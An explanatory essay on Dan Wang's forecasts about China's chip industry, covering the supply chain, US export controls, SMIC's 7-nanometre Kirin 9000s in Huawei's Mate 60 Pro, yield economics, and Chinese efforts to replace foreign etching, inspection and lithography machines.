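# Dan Wang on China's drive to make its own chips: Huawei, SMIC and domestic chipmaking equipment

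## Dan Wang and the supply chain behind an advanced chip

Dan Wang is a technology analyst and writer who studies how China builds industrial capability. From 2017 to 2023 he was the technology analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, an economics research firm, and lived in Hong Kong, Beijing and then Shanghai. According to his Hoover Institution staff profile, *Dan Wang*, he covered American technology restrictions, their impact on leading Chinese companies, and China's growing capabilities in semiconductors, clean technology and advanced manufacturing. He then joined the Paul Tsai China Center at Yale Law School, and is now a research fellow at Hoover, a research centre at Stanford University.

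Outside his work for Gavekal, Wang became known for the long annual letters on his website, which cover industrial policy, books and food. His essays for *Foreign Affairs* include "China's Sputnik Moment?" and, with Arthur Kroeber, "The Real China Model". His book *Breakneck: China's Quest to Engineer the Future* came out in August 2025. Wang thinks of it as seven more annual letters, six on China and one on the United States.

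Wang thinks China will fix most of its weakness in chips. He expects Chinese firms to make products that are good enough and a few years behind the leaders. He does not expect them to match TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced processors, or ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced machines for printing them. Much of the evidence for and against this view comes from the Chinese-made processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone, China's attempt to replace foreign chipmaking machines, and how accurate Wang's own dated forecasts have been. Judging this evidence takes some knowledge of how a chip is made and who controls each step.

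### From design to package

Chips are generally smaller than a postage stamp and contain billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. The main processor of a Huawei phone begins at HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, where engineers specify in code what the chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then helps them turn the code into a physical layout of transistors and wiring. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics lead the EDA market. The Washington think tank CSIS reported in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that all three had their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, although Siemens of Germany owns Mentor. American firms such as Apple, Qualcomm and Nvidia also lead in chip design.

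HiSilicon has no factory, so it sends the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Until 2020 its foundry for advanced chips was TSMC, which leads the field, ahead of Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The leading Chinese foundry is SMIC, in Shanghai.

The foundry builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and etching machines cut the pattern into the film underneath. Other machines clean, polish and inspect the wafer before the cycle starts again. Making an advanced chip takes months and hundreds of these steps.

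Foundries buy these machines from other companies. ASML dominates lithography, three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are strong in deposition, etching and inspection, and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes in several categories. The Chinese equipment makers include Naura and AMEC, which sell etching and deposition machines, and SMEE, which works on lithography. CSIS pointed out that American suppliers' engineers often have to be on site constantly to advise, troubleshoot and make repairs, so a government that can order them home can disrupt the use of equipment a factory already owns.

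In the last stage, packaging, a company cuts the wafer into chips, mounts each one on a base with electrical connections, seals it and tests it. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are the largest specialists. China's JCET is close behind them, so China lags less in packaging than in any other stage.

### Nodes, light and yield

The industry sorts manufacturing processes into generations called nodes, with labels such as "14-nanometre" or "7-nanometre". A smaller number means denser chips. The number once referred to a physical dimension on the chip, but it no longer does.

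How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. The standard formula is

smallest half-pitch = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens system gathers, and *k* covers everything else in the process, with a practical minimum a little under 0.3. Deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV) for advanced chips uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and, with a film of water between lens and wafer, reaches an aperture of 1.35. With *k* at 0.3, the formula gives a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which gives a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres even with the smaller aperture of 0.33 in ASML's standard EUV machines.

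ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* judged that this ban should "in principle" put chips at the three- and two-nanometre nodes out of China's reach. The ban leaves larger nodes within reach, because a foundry with only DUV machines can still go below the 43-nanometre limit through multiple patterning, building one dense layer through several rounds of printing or etching. Each extra round takes machine time and increases the risk of ruining the wafer.

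This is why yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters. In the simplest model, yield falls exponentially with the chip's area, *A*, and the density of defects, *D*: *Y* = e^(−*AD*). On a production line with one defect per ten square centimetres, about 90 per cent of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would work, compared with about 45 per cent of AI processors measuring eight square centimetres. A foundry pays for the whole wafer, so halving the yield doubles the cost of each good chip. A working chip therefore shows that a new process is possible, but doesn't show whether anyone can make money from it.

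### What the United States has blocked

Before 2018, as Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* recounts, American policy let firms across the semiconductor supply chain sell a range of products and services in China, which earned them revenue and also helped China develop some competitive capabilities. The main changes since then are these:

- May 2019: The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, the list of organisations to which exports need a licence. This blocked unlicensed sales of American components, software and technology to Huawei. TSMC could still make HiSilicon's chips in Taiwan.
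- May and August 2020: The department extended the licence requirement to foreign products made with American technology, first for chips that Huawei had designed and then for chips from anyone. TSMC uses American equipment, so Huawei lost its foundry.
- December 2020: SMIC joined the Entity List. The department said it would presume denial for equipment needed specifically for nodes of 10 nanometres and below.
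- 7 October 2022: New controls applied to China as a whole. They blocked sales of the most powerful AI chips and barred foundries anywhere from making such chips for Chinese designers. They also cut off American equipment for processors at roughly 16 nanometres and below, with separate thresholds for memory chips, and American components for China's own equipment makers.
- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands began to require licences for advanced chipmaking equipment, including ASML's better DUV machines. In October the United States tightened its limits on AI chips.
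- December 2024: The controls grew to cover more foreign-made chipmaking tools containing American technology. They also took in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. The Asia Group, in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), expected Japan and the Netherlands to announce related policies in exchange for carve-outs.
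- September 2025: A new rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The government suspended it that November and, by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), has put it off until 10 January 2027.
- December 2025 and January 2026: Washington loosened one control and opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, as press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service (2026) record.
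- 19 November 2026: Exporters now need a licence to supply controlled AI chips to data centres, in any country, that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Foundries and packaging firms also have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients.

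Congress may go further with the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China. Up to $9 billion of sales are at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026, when the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, took his objections directly to Congress, as reported in The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

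The list is long, but it never amounted to an embargo on the industry. According to the September 2025 update of the Congressional Research Service report, China still had access to mature-node technology, materials, some equipment and training for Chinese staff, among other things.

### Wang's view before 2021

Around the start of 2021, soon after SMIC's listing, Wang gave an interview to The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business. He said China had figured out the basics of most semiconductor technologies but led in none. He put SMIC about five years behind TSMC, on a generous estimate. HiSilicon could design very sophisticated phone chips, but Wang regarded design as the easier part, because manufacturing requires billions of dollars of equipment, as well as process knowledge that Chinese firms had not managed to accumulate.

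The five-year figure is about right, though on the low side. Intel began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2014, and SMIC reported its first revenue from that node at the end of 2019, five years later. CSIS dated SMIC's mass production to 2022, which makes the gap eight years. First revenue is weak evidence of good yield or large volume, and much of the disagreement over how far behind China is comes from which of these milestones people use.

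Wang saw the greatest weakness further up the chain, in chipmaking equipment and EDA software. China's chipmakers had failed to catch up even while they could mostly buy the best tools. Now they might lose access to those tools, and in the worst case they would have to wait for domestic suppliers to improve before they could manufacture anything. He found it very hard to see how they could lead in the short or medium term.

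His long-term view was much more hopeful, for reasons he had set out in his 2019 letter. There he divided technology into tools, written instructions such as blueprints, and process knowledge, the production skill that people gain through work and cannot fully write down. He considered process knowledge the most important, and compared it to the cooking experience a person needs even with a good kitchen and a detailed recipe. He argued that Chinese workers were gaining more of this skill than anyone else because they made most of the world's goods. His main example was the smartphone. Apple had trained huge numbers of workers in China, and by one academic estimate the Chinese share of the value added in each phone rose from 4 to 25 per cent in a decade. He wrote that China's technology foundation was "fragile, but it will patch up", and predicted that Chinese workers would in time be able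 to copy the mostly foreign machines they operated.

Wang made other arguments in the interview and in his *2020 letter*. He argued that Chinese engineers only had to reproduce existing technology, which is easier than inventing it, and that no country had ever kept a key technology to itself forever. Progress at the leading edge was becoming very expensive, while much of the new demand, for chips in traffic lights and household goods, could be met with older nodes that China could mostly make already. He also thought the restrictions were bringing Chinese suppliers customers they had never had.

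The step from operating a machine to building one seems to me the weakest in this argument. A technician at SMIC who runs an ASML scanner every day learns a lot about making chips with it, but little about how to polish its lenses or build its light source. By Wang's theory, people learn those skills by doing that work, at ASML and its suppliers. The dependence on visiting engineers that CSIS described also suggests that running the machines teaches little about building them. The smartphone is also an easier case than lithography, because Apple wanted its Chinese suppliers to learn.

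Wang saw at least part of this problem. He called his case "theoretical and a priori" and allowed that workers might never understand their tools well enough to replicate them. A year later he still thought Chinese engineers might never make the breakthroughs that would free them from foreign supply, though he considered complete failure unlikely. In 2019 he expected that, if they succeeded, Chinese firms would reach the technological frontier and push it forward, a bolder forecast than his later ones and well beyond "good enough and a few years behind".

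Wang was gloomy about Huawei. Phones had brought in more than half of its revenue, and it could no longer get the components to build them in the hundreds of millions. He told The Wire China that the company would have "a very hard time" without some relief from the incoming Biden administration. He expected it to survive in some form, perhaps with a bigger car business, but thought it would not be the company people knew if it sold neither smartphones nor 5G base stations.

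## The Chinese-made chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

For two years after Wang's interview, his pessimism about Huawei looked justified. The company's revenue fell 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021. It sold most of its smartphone business, which became a separate company called Honor, and saved its stockpile of chips for network equipment and its most expensive phones. Early in 2023 Huawei hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

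Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on 29 August 2023. American export controls should have made a 5G phone like this very hard to build, and Huawei gave little detail about the chips inside, as Li (2023) reported in *US-China tech war*. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the controls, was visiting China at the time. Fortune (2023) treated the timing as a coincidence. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, called it an "orchestrated snub", and ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) took the same view. Chinese social media users made Raimondo the phone's "spokesperson" in mock advertisements, one of which Global Voices (2023) reproduced.

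HiSilicon designed the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000s. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to see how they work, soon concluded that SMIC had made it, based on markings and other features on the die, the bare piece of silicon. The analysts then measured the spacing of the transistors' parts and of the lowest layers of metal wiring. The features were finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process but coarser than those of the 5-nanometre chips they had examined. They concluded that SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process called N+2, without EUV.

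SMIC had sold 7-nanometre chips before. By July 2022 at the latest, it was making them for cryptocurrency mining with an earlier process, N+1. Mining chips are easier to make because they don't need the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor does. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes N+2 as SMIC's second-generation 7-nanometre process, and the Kirin as the first complete phone-type processor that TechInsights had found from a Chinese foundry at this level. In *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said that N+1 was closer to 10 nanometres. If so, N+2 was SMIC's first real 7-nanometre process.

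The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2 per cent more than the Kirin 9000's, which TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020. But TSMC had used its 5-nanometre process, so Huawei's new flagship chip was a generation behind its old one in manufacturing.

### How DUV machines can make it

By the resolution formula, a single DUV exposure can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres at best, a half-pitch of roughly 40. The finest metal wiring in a 7-nanometre chip repeats about every 40 nanometres, which is too fine for a single exposure.

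Multiple patterning makes up the difference. In its simplest form, the foundry divides the lines between two masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. It prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Each exposure prints lines 80 nanometres apart, so the lines in the finished layer are 40 nanometres apart. The two exposures are difficult to align. If the lines and gaps should each be 20 nanometres wide and the second exposure lands 4 nanometres to one side, one gap shrinks to 16 nanometres and the next grows to 24. A larger error can make neighbouring wires touch.

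Another method needs only one exposure for the lines. The foundry prints widely spaced lines, covers them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on their sides. It then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow strips for each. Repeating the process gives four strips per line. The strips are all long and parallel, so the foundry needs more exposures to cut them into separate wires.

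The losses from extra rounds compound. If a wafer goes through 60 rounds and each leaves 99.5 per cent of the chips unharmed, about 74 per cent survive. With 80 rounds, about 67 per cent survive, and the wafer also costs more to process.

As CSIS pointed out, TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips without EUV by 2018, and moved to EUV later because it is faster and more reliable. SMIC therefore didn't have to discover how to do this itself. Wang had this kind of catching up in mind when he said Chinese engineers only had to reproduce what others had already done.

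### Yield and volume

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 600 dies the size of the Kirin 9000s. At 90 per cent yield it gives 540 good chips, and at 50 per cent it gives 300. If processing the wafer costs $10,000 (a round figure for illustration), each good chip costs about $19 at the higher yield and $33 at the lower, or 1.8 times as much.

SMIC's yield was the main unknown in September 2023. Some commentators put it at 10 per cent, or 60 good chips per wafer. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, called that figure nonsense. Their sources in China told them SMIC's process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's rate on more advanced processes. In the simple exponential model, that would leave about 86 per cent of Kirin dies free of defects.

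They admitted that this was hearsay and offered two other pieces of evidence. Microscope images of the chip showed straight, even structures, whereas a poor process often leaves wavy ones. Benchmark scores that owners posted online also varied little from phone to phone. Performance had varied by as much as 10 per cent when Samsung had trouble making a Qualcomm phone chip.

Similar benchmark results across phones don't prove that the yield was good, because buyers only see the chips that passed Huawei's tests. A company that threw away most of each wafer could also ship phones that perform alike. ChinaTalk guessed that the yield was "not a complete joke", since a serious company would gain little from selling a few thousand phones at an enormous loss. But it acknowledged that Huawei might have rushed the launch to persuade the Chinese state to keep funding advanced chips.

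By September 2023, Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones that year, roughly half of them with the new chip, according to CSIS. Making 20 million chips would need about 67,000 wafers at a 50 per cent yield, or 333,000 at 10 per cent. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's first 7-nanometre factory could process 30,000 wafers a month. They assumed that it had 15 of ASML's better DUV machines, each exposing 165 wafer layers an hour, and that each wafer needed 60 layers exposed.

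That estimate allows no time for repairs, and SMIC did not expect to have all 15 machines in place until mid-2024. Even so, the full factory could make 20 million chips in a little over two months at a 50 per cent yield. At 10 per cent it would need 11 months, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's plans for 2023. A mediocre yield would easily be enough to meet those plans, so strong phone sales are weak evidence that SMIC was making the chip profitably.

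### The dispute over what the chip proved

National security adviser Jake Sullivan said the US government would seek "more information" about the chip, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. In October Raimondo told a Senate committee that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and asked for "different tools" to enforce the controls. She later played the chip down, according to Techzine's *Advanced Huawei chip doesn’t impress US Commerce Secretary*.

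Analysts outside government who disagreed about almost everything else agreed that SMIC had made the chip with foreign machines. CSIS's industry sources said that all of China's equipment makers together could supply less than 10 per cent of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre factory needs. CSIS also thought that Huawei had probably designed the chip with pirated American software. Huawei had announced its own design tools for 14 nanometres only in March 2023, too late to have 7-nanometre tools ready for this phone. The phone's memory came from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei and was investigating.

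Patel and colleagues concluded that the controls had failed. Most of the machines that make 7-nanometre chips also make 28-nanometre ones, and they wrote that SMIC was buying machines for the older node and using them for the newer one. ASML could still sell China the 1980i, the DUV model that TSMC had used to expand its 7-nanometre production to more than 100,000 wafers a month. But they believed further restrictions could stop China's chip industry "in its tracks", and listed more than a dozen, on everything from photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) to servicing. Patel compared the problem to a 200-piece jigsaw in which China could make one missing piece itself, but not 100.

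In *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023), Douglas Fuller, who studies Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, put the blame more narrowly, calling the chip "a direct result of loose licensing". By his account, SMIC ordered machines in the name of its older factories when only its advanced Shanghai factory could plausibly use them, and intermediaries bought the spare parts. The Commerce Department was much stricter with YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, which had to shelve its most advanced product, at least for a time.

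The contrast with YMTC is good evidence that enforcement mattered, although memory and processors depend on different machines and Fuller's account of the licensing relies partly on an anonymous interview. Fuller expected strict licensing and a lack of servicing to eventually push SMIC back from 7 to 14 nanometres.

CSIS called the chip "a legitimate breakthrough" and put more weight on timing and SMIC's own skill. The December 2020 rule presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" at 10 nanometres and below. Almost nothing except EUV fits that description, because factories can sometimes reuse 90 per cent or more of their equipment between neighbouring nodes. The department approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a Reuters count that CSIS cited. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, which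 put much of the development before the broad controls of October 2022. CSIS judged that in 2021 SMIC needed more experience with the machines it already owned, not necessarily more machines.

Wang's view depends on this reading. He calls this kind of experience process knowledge, and his view requires that Chinese engineers can build it up under pressure. His view is compatible with Fuller's account of how SMIC got its machines. It is also compatible with the controls having worked, since China could still repair its weaknesses under them, but more slowly. A slide back to 14 nanometres would have weakened Wang's case, because it would have meant that SMIC's progress depended more on foreign spare parts than on what its engineers had learned.

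Even CSIS's account supports Wang only in part. Its sources said SMIC had received significant technical advice from foreigners before and after October 2022, so some of the skill came from abroad.

### What Wang has said about it

Weeks before the launch, Wang (2023) suggested in *China notes, July ’23* that Chinese chips might be too weak for the latest iPhone but good enough for most electric cars. The Kirin 9000s did somewhat better than that. Patel and colleagues rated its performance and power use as comparable to those of Qualcomm chips that were one to two years old, and its modem as comparable to Qualcomm's best. The chip was well behind the 3-nanometre TSMC processor in the iPhone 15 Pro, which Apple released that September, but it was good enough for an expensive phone, which demands more of a chip than most cars do.

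Wang seems to have said little about the chip itself, and the main essay of his *2023 letter* doesn't mention it. In August 2025, he and Arthur Kroeber discussed SMIC's 7-nanometre chips in their essay "The Real China Model", which appears in Kritik Bakış's *Beijing’s Enduring Formula for Wealth and Power* (2025). They called the chips a breakthrough that had seemed unlikely after the sanctions on SMIC, but added that the company was still far less profitable than TSMC. They also described Huawei as one of China's leading semiconductor innovators, after it had spent billions on replacing American chips.

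*Breakneck* criticises the belief that America could strangle China through export controls, according to a review in Programmable Mutter, the newsletter of Henry Farrell, a political scientist and friend of Wang's. That criticism concerns the policy as a whole and doesn't show what Wang thinks of this chip's yield, its cost or the foreign machines used to make it.

### Later phones and SMIC's next process

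Huawei's next flagship phones after the Mate 60 Pro also used chips made with SMIC's N+2 process. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on a teardown of the Pura 70, which had a newer N+2 processor, the Kirin 9010. The Mate 70, released that November, also used an N+2 chip. For more than a year, Huawei improved its phone chips mainly through design while SMIC's manufacturing process did not advance, at least in the phones that people could buy and take apart.

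At the end of 2025, the Mate 80 series introduced the first phone processor made with a process called N+3, again without EUV. N+3 packs transistors more densely than N+2 but less densely than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Patel and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that Huawei and SMIC would have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, which was right about the timing but somewhat too optimistic about the density.

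They had also estimated that lithography would cost 55 to 60 per cent more without EUV. Lithography makes up about 30 per cent of the cost of a 5-nanometre process, so the total would rise by a little under 20 per cent, before counting the extra chips that fail. A state that wants its own supply can afford to subsidise the increase, but a foundry competing with TSMC for customers would find it much harder to absorb.

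SMIC's lag behind TSMC has barely changed. TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC's version reached a phone in 2023. TSMC's 5-nanometre process reached phones in 2020, and SMIC's looser equivalent followed about five years later. Wang estimated the gap at five years at the start of 2021. In July 2025, Chris Miller put it at five to six years and blamed SMIC's dependence on Western equipment (TBPN, *Chip War author Chris Miller*, 2025). SMIC has kept pace without EUV, which is impressive, but each new node requires more rounds of patterning on the same DUV machines.

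## Replacing foreign chipmaking equipment

SMIC made all of these processors mainly on foreign machines, so its progress doesn't show whether China could make advanced chips without them. Wang has thought since 2019 that China eventually could, and in 2021 he added that American restrictions were speeding this up.

Wang argues that Chinese technology companies used to buy the best products available, which were usually American, because they wanted to compete worldwide. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay of July 2021, he pointed out that a Huawei phone had a Chinese-designed processor but otherwise contained about as much American hardware as an iPhone. Chipmakers had an even stronger reason to buy foreign machines. A faulty etching machine can ruin wafers after months of work, and that loss quickly exceeds any saving on the machine's price. Chinese toolmakers needed a working factory to improve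 their machines, but no good factory would use them until they had improved.

By Wang's account, blacklisting changed this. He wrote in his *2021 letter* that it gave private firms "for the first time ever a business case" for building up Chinese suppliers. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay he compared Huawei to NASA, which in the 1960s would pay almost any price for the integrated circuits it needed to reach the moon. Huawei also had plenty of cash and cared more about whether a component worked than what it cost. Small Chinese suppliers that had never had a chance of selling to Huawei began to receive orders, money and technical help.

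The orders matter because they help toolmakers build process knowledge. A machine in a busy factory fails in ways that never came up in the toolmaker's workshop, and the toolmaker's engineers find the causes and build a better version. If Wang is right that people learn production mostly by doing it, a toolmaker can learn things from filling an order that it can't learn from a research grant.

In 2019, Wang hypothesized that Chinese workers would learn to "replicate the tooling and make just as good final products". He quotes this in his *2025 letter* and describes it as closer to the consensus than it used to be. But he named semiconductors and aviation as the two fields where China was still substantially behind, so the hypothesis has held up best where the tools are easier to copy. His 2021 argument fixes one weakness in the 2019 hypothesis, because an order for a Chinese machine gives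 practice to both the engineers who build it and the technicians who run it.

### Chips and rockets

In July 2023 Wang gave a reason to doubt that the Chinese state could manage this well. The Communist Party had set up a Central Commission for Science and Technology, and he thought Beijing was starting to treat chips like spaceflight or the atomic bomb. He considered chips "much more challenging than rockets". A space agency has to get a heavy object off the ground and can control its whole supply chain, while a chipmaker has to work out its process with suppliers and customers that have their own businesses to run.

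When a foundry changes the film it deposits on its wafers, an etching recipe that suited the old film may cut too deep or leave residue. To correct this, the toolmaker needs the foundry's wafers, and the foundry needs the toolmaker's engineers to explain what the machine can do. The two companies have to make these adjustments themselves, even if a ministry pays them both.

In Wang's best case for central direction, state scientists would correctly identify every technology China has to master and coordinate the work well. He found little in the history of central planning to suggest this would happen, and thought that even then the scientists would probably miss the next big invention, as Beijing had missed the mRNA vaccine. Missing new inventions matters less for chipmaking equipment, where China is mostly trying to reproduce machines that already exist.

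Wang used NASA as a model in 2021 and warned against running chips as a space programme in 2023. These views are consistent, because guaranteed demand can help toolmakers even if central control gets in their way. In the 2021 comparison, NASA is a customer that companies compete to supply. Wang makes the same point in his 2021 letter, where he describes the Pentagon and NASA as the American chip industry's first customers and says venture capital funded some of the companies. In 2023 he was objecting to the state managing the industry.

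The restrictions brought Chinese toolmakers customers, but they also gave Beijing a reason to take charge. They may also keep toolmakers away from the best partners. Fuller warned in 2023 of a "Galapagos effect", in which Chinese equipment makers work only with less advanced factories at home, lose touch with global trends and fall further behind.

In practice, Beijing's approach falls between market competition and a centrally run state programme. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), Huawei leads a network of roughly 2,000 companies across the supply chain, and about thirty organisations in it work on advanced lithography. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the state planning agency support Huawei's leading role. SMIC and the older equipment makers cooperate with the network but also compete with it for money and influence. Huawei designs chips and is building its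 own factories, so it knows better than a ministry what it needs from a machine. But its power makes other companies wary, and those that fear it as a future rival have good reason to withhold some information from it.

### Etching and deposition

Chinese suppliers have made the most progress in etching and deposition machines. Fuller collected figures for the memory maker YMTC and two foundries: Hua Hong, which mostly uses older nodes, and state-controlled GTA, which uses even older ones.

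| Buyer | Period | Chinese share of etching machines bought | Chinese share of deposition machines bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 2021 | 21% | 10% |
| Hua Hong | January–October 2022 | 38% | 14% |
| GTA | January–October 2022 | 87% | 53% |

AMEC was the largest Chinese supplier of etching machines to YMTC and Hua Hong, and Naura was the largest to GTA. The main Chinese sellers of deposition machines were Naura and a smaller company, Piotech. Across Chinese foundries, the domestic share of deposition purchases rose from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022. Wang's argument implies such an increase, which came after the restrictions on Huawei and SMIC and mostly before the much broader controls of October 2022.

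These shares probably make the Chinese companies look stronger than they were. The etching percentages for Hua Hong match whole numbers of machines almost exactly: 22 from Lam Research, 13 from AMEC, 5 from Tokyo Electron and 4 from Naura, out of 45. That suggests they are based on the number of machines, regardless of price, and the simpler machines that Chinese companies sell tend to be cheaper. Fuller himself made this objection to figures from the Chinese investment bank Huatai that showed domestic makers winning almost half of all orders in early 2023. Huatai's figures also left out most of the advanced factories. In 2021 Chinese companies had less than 3 per cent of the global equipment market.

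GTA's enthusiasm may also have had more to do with its owner than with any business case. Even where Chinese machines had a high share, they couldn't necessarily do the hardest jobs. In 2023 AMEC's etching machines handled non-critical and semi-critical steps at 28 nanometres but only non-critical ones at 5 nanometres, while Naura's range stopped at 28 nanometres.

China's memory makers are a tougher test, because they lost access to American equipment altogether. YMTC has worked without new American tools or servicing since 2022, and CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, has been cut off from American tools since January 2025. Both have kept operating, and American Affairs describes CXMT as a key incubator for Chinese toolmakers. It expects the toolmakers to apply what they learn there to processors, which are somewhat harder to make. It also predicts that by 2028 new Chinese factories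 will be able to run with half their tools made in China, even without government support, which it says would have been inconceivable in 2022.

Half is a large share, but a factory needs all its tools to run. Chinese companies also didn't get all the business that the Americans lost. Companies from other countries supplied much of the equipment instead, according to Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, an investor's summary of a European Commission study. Naura and AMEC did gain the new customers Wang describes, but they had to share them with foreign competitors.

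### Inspection

Inspection machines look for defects, and metrology machines measure whether each layer has the right thickness, width and position. Both directly affect yield, so chipmakers are reluctant to try an unproven supplier. A faulty inspection machine is particularly risky because it may miss defects without showing any sign of a fault, and the factory then keeps processing bad wafers for weeks before finding out.

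KLA, the American leader, uses data its machines collect in the world's most advanced factories to make its next machines more precise. Those factories then buy more KLA machines, which collect more data. Competitors can't easily buy this advantage. In 2023 Fuller found that Chinese makers had got little further than simple jobs such as checking blank wafers before production starts.

This is strong evidence for Wang's point about joint development. A Chinese company could copy a KLA machine's lenses and detectors and still not know which faint marks on a 5-nanometre wafer will make a chip fail. It can learn that only from a factory that makes such wafers, and China has very few such factories.

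SiCarrier, a state-backed toolmaker in Shenzhen with close links to Huawei, is trying to close the gap. At a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, it showed machines for inspection, metrology, etching and deposition. American Affairs also reports that Chinese metrology tools now work well with multiple patterning. If so, the toolmakers have moved well beyond blank wafers since 2023. Without market share figures, though, it is hard to tell how many factories trust their tools for critical measurements.

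### The first Chinese DUV machines

For years lithography was the clearest failure in China's attempt to replace foreign equipment. SMEE, the Shanghai lithography company, was regularly reported to be close to a breakthrough, but none of its advanced machines reached mass production. In late 2023 state media promised a 28-nanometre machine by the end of the year. Fuller advised caution and noted that China had no commercial presence in lithography.

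In July 2026 two people told The Information, a technology news site, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started producing immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. They said it planned to deliver the first ones to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT that year, as ChinaTechNews recounted in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Neither person would name the company, but SMEE fits the description. ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, described the programme as moving towards limited commercial deployment.

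China makes about five DUV machines a year and ASML makes about 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. If the Chinese machines were as fast and reliable as ASML's, five would be enough for 10,000 advanced wafers a month, at the rate Patel and colleagues assumed for SMIC's ASML machines. American Affairs estimated that SMIC already had enough ASML machines to expand to about 70,000 a month.

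The news is compatible with a forecast published a month earlier by the AI Futures Project, a research group that makes predictions about AI, though the two appeared to conflict. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) suggested the mid-2030s as a starting point for predicting when China would have DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips in large-scale commercial use. A first batch doesn't meet that standard. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, so a maker that produces five a year is a long way from replacing them.

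A machine in SMIC's factory is much more useful to its maker than a demonstration model, because SMIC's engineers can compare it, wafer by wafer, with the ASML machine next to it and tell the maker what is wrong. Wang's argument depends on this kind of practice, which has only just begun in lithography.

### What an EUV machine needs

EUV is even harder because almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. The machine therefore has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

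ASML's machines make EUV light from droplets of molten tin. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets a second, each of them twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into plasma, which gives off the light. The source has to do this for months without covering its mirrors in tin.

The mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and even a very good one reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. The light reflects off roughly ten mirrors and the mask on its way to the wafer, and eleven reflections leave 0.7¹¹ of it, or about 2 per cent. A 250-watt source, roughly what ASML needed for mass production, therefore delivers about 5 watts to the wafer. The mirrors also have to be smooth to a small fraction of a nanometre, or they blur the pattern.

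Finally, the machine needs two precision stages, one to carry the mask and one to carry the wafer. The optics shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer. Both stages accelerate hard and change direction constantly, but have to stay aligned to within a nanometre or two.

A foundry can try out one Chinese etching machine among many foreign ones and remove it if it fails, but it can't test part of a lithography machine this way because the light source, mirrors and stages only work as a system. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, including the German companies Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the laser. Each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. EUV machines have never been available in China, so workers there haven't been able to learn from using them, as Wang hypothesizes they do with the latest tools.

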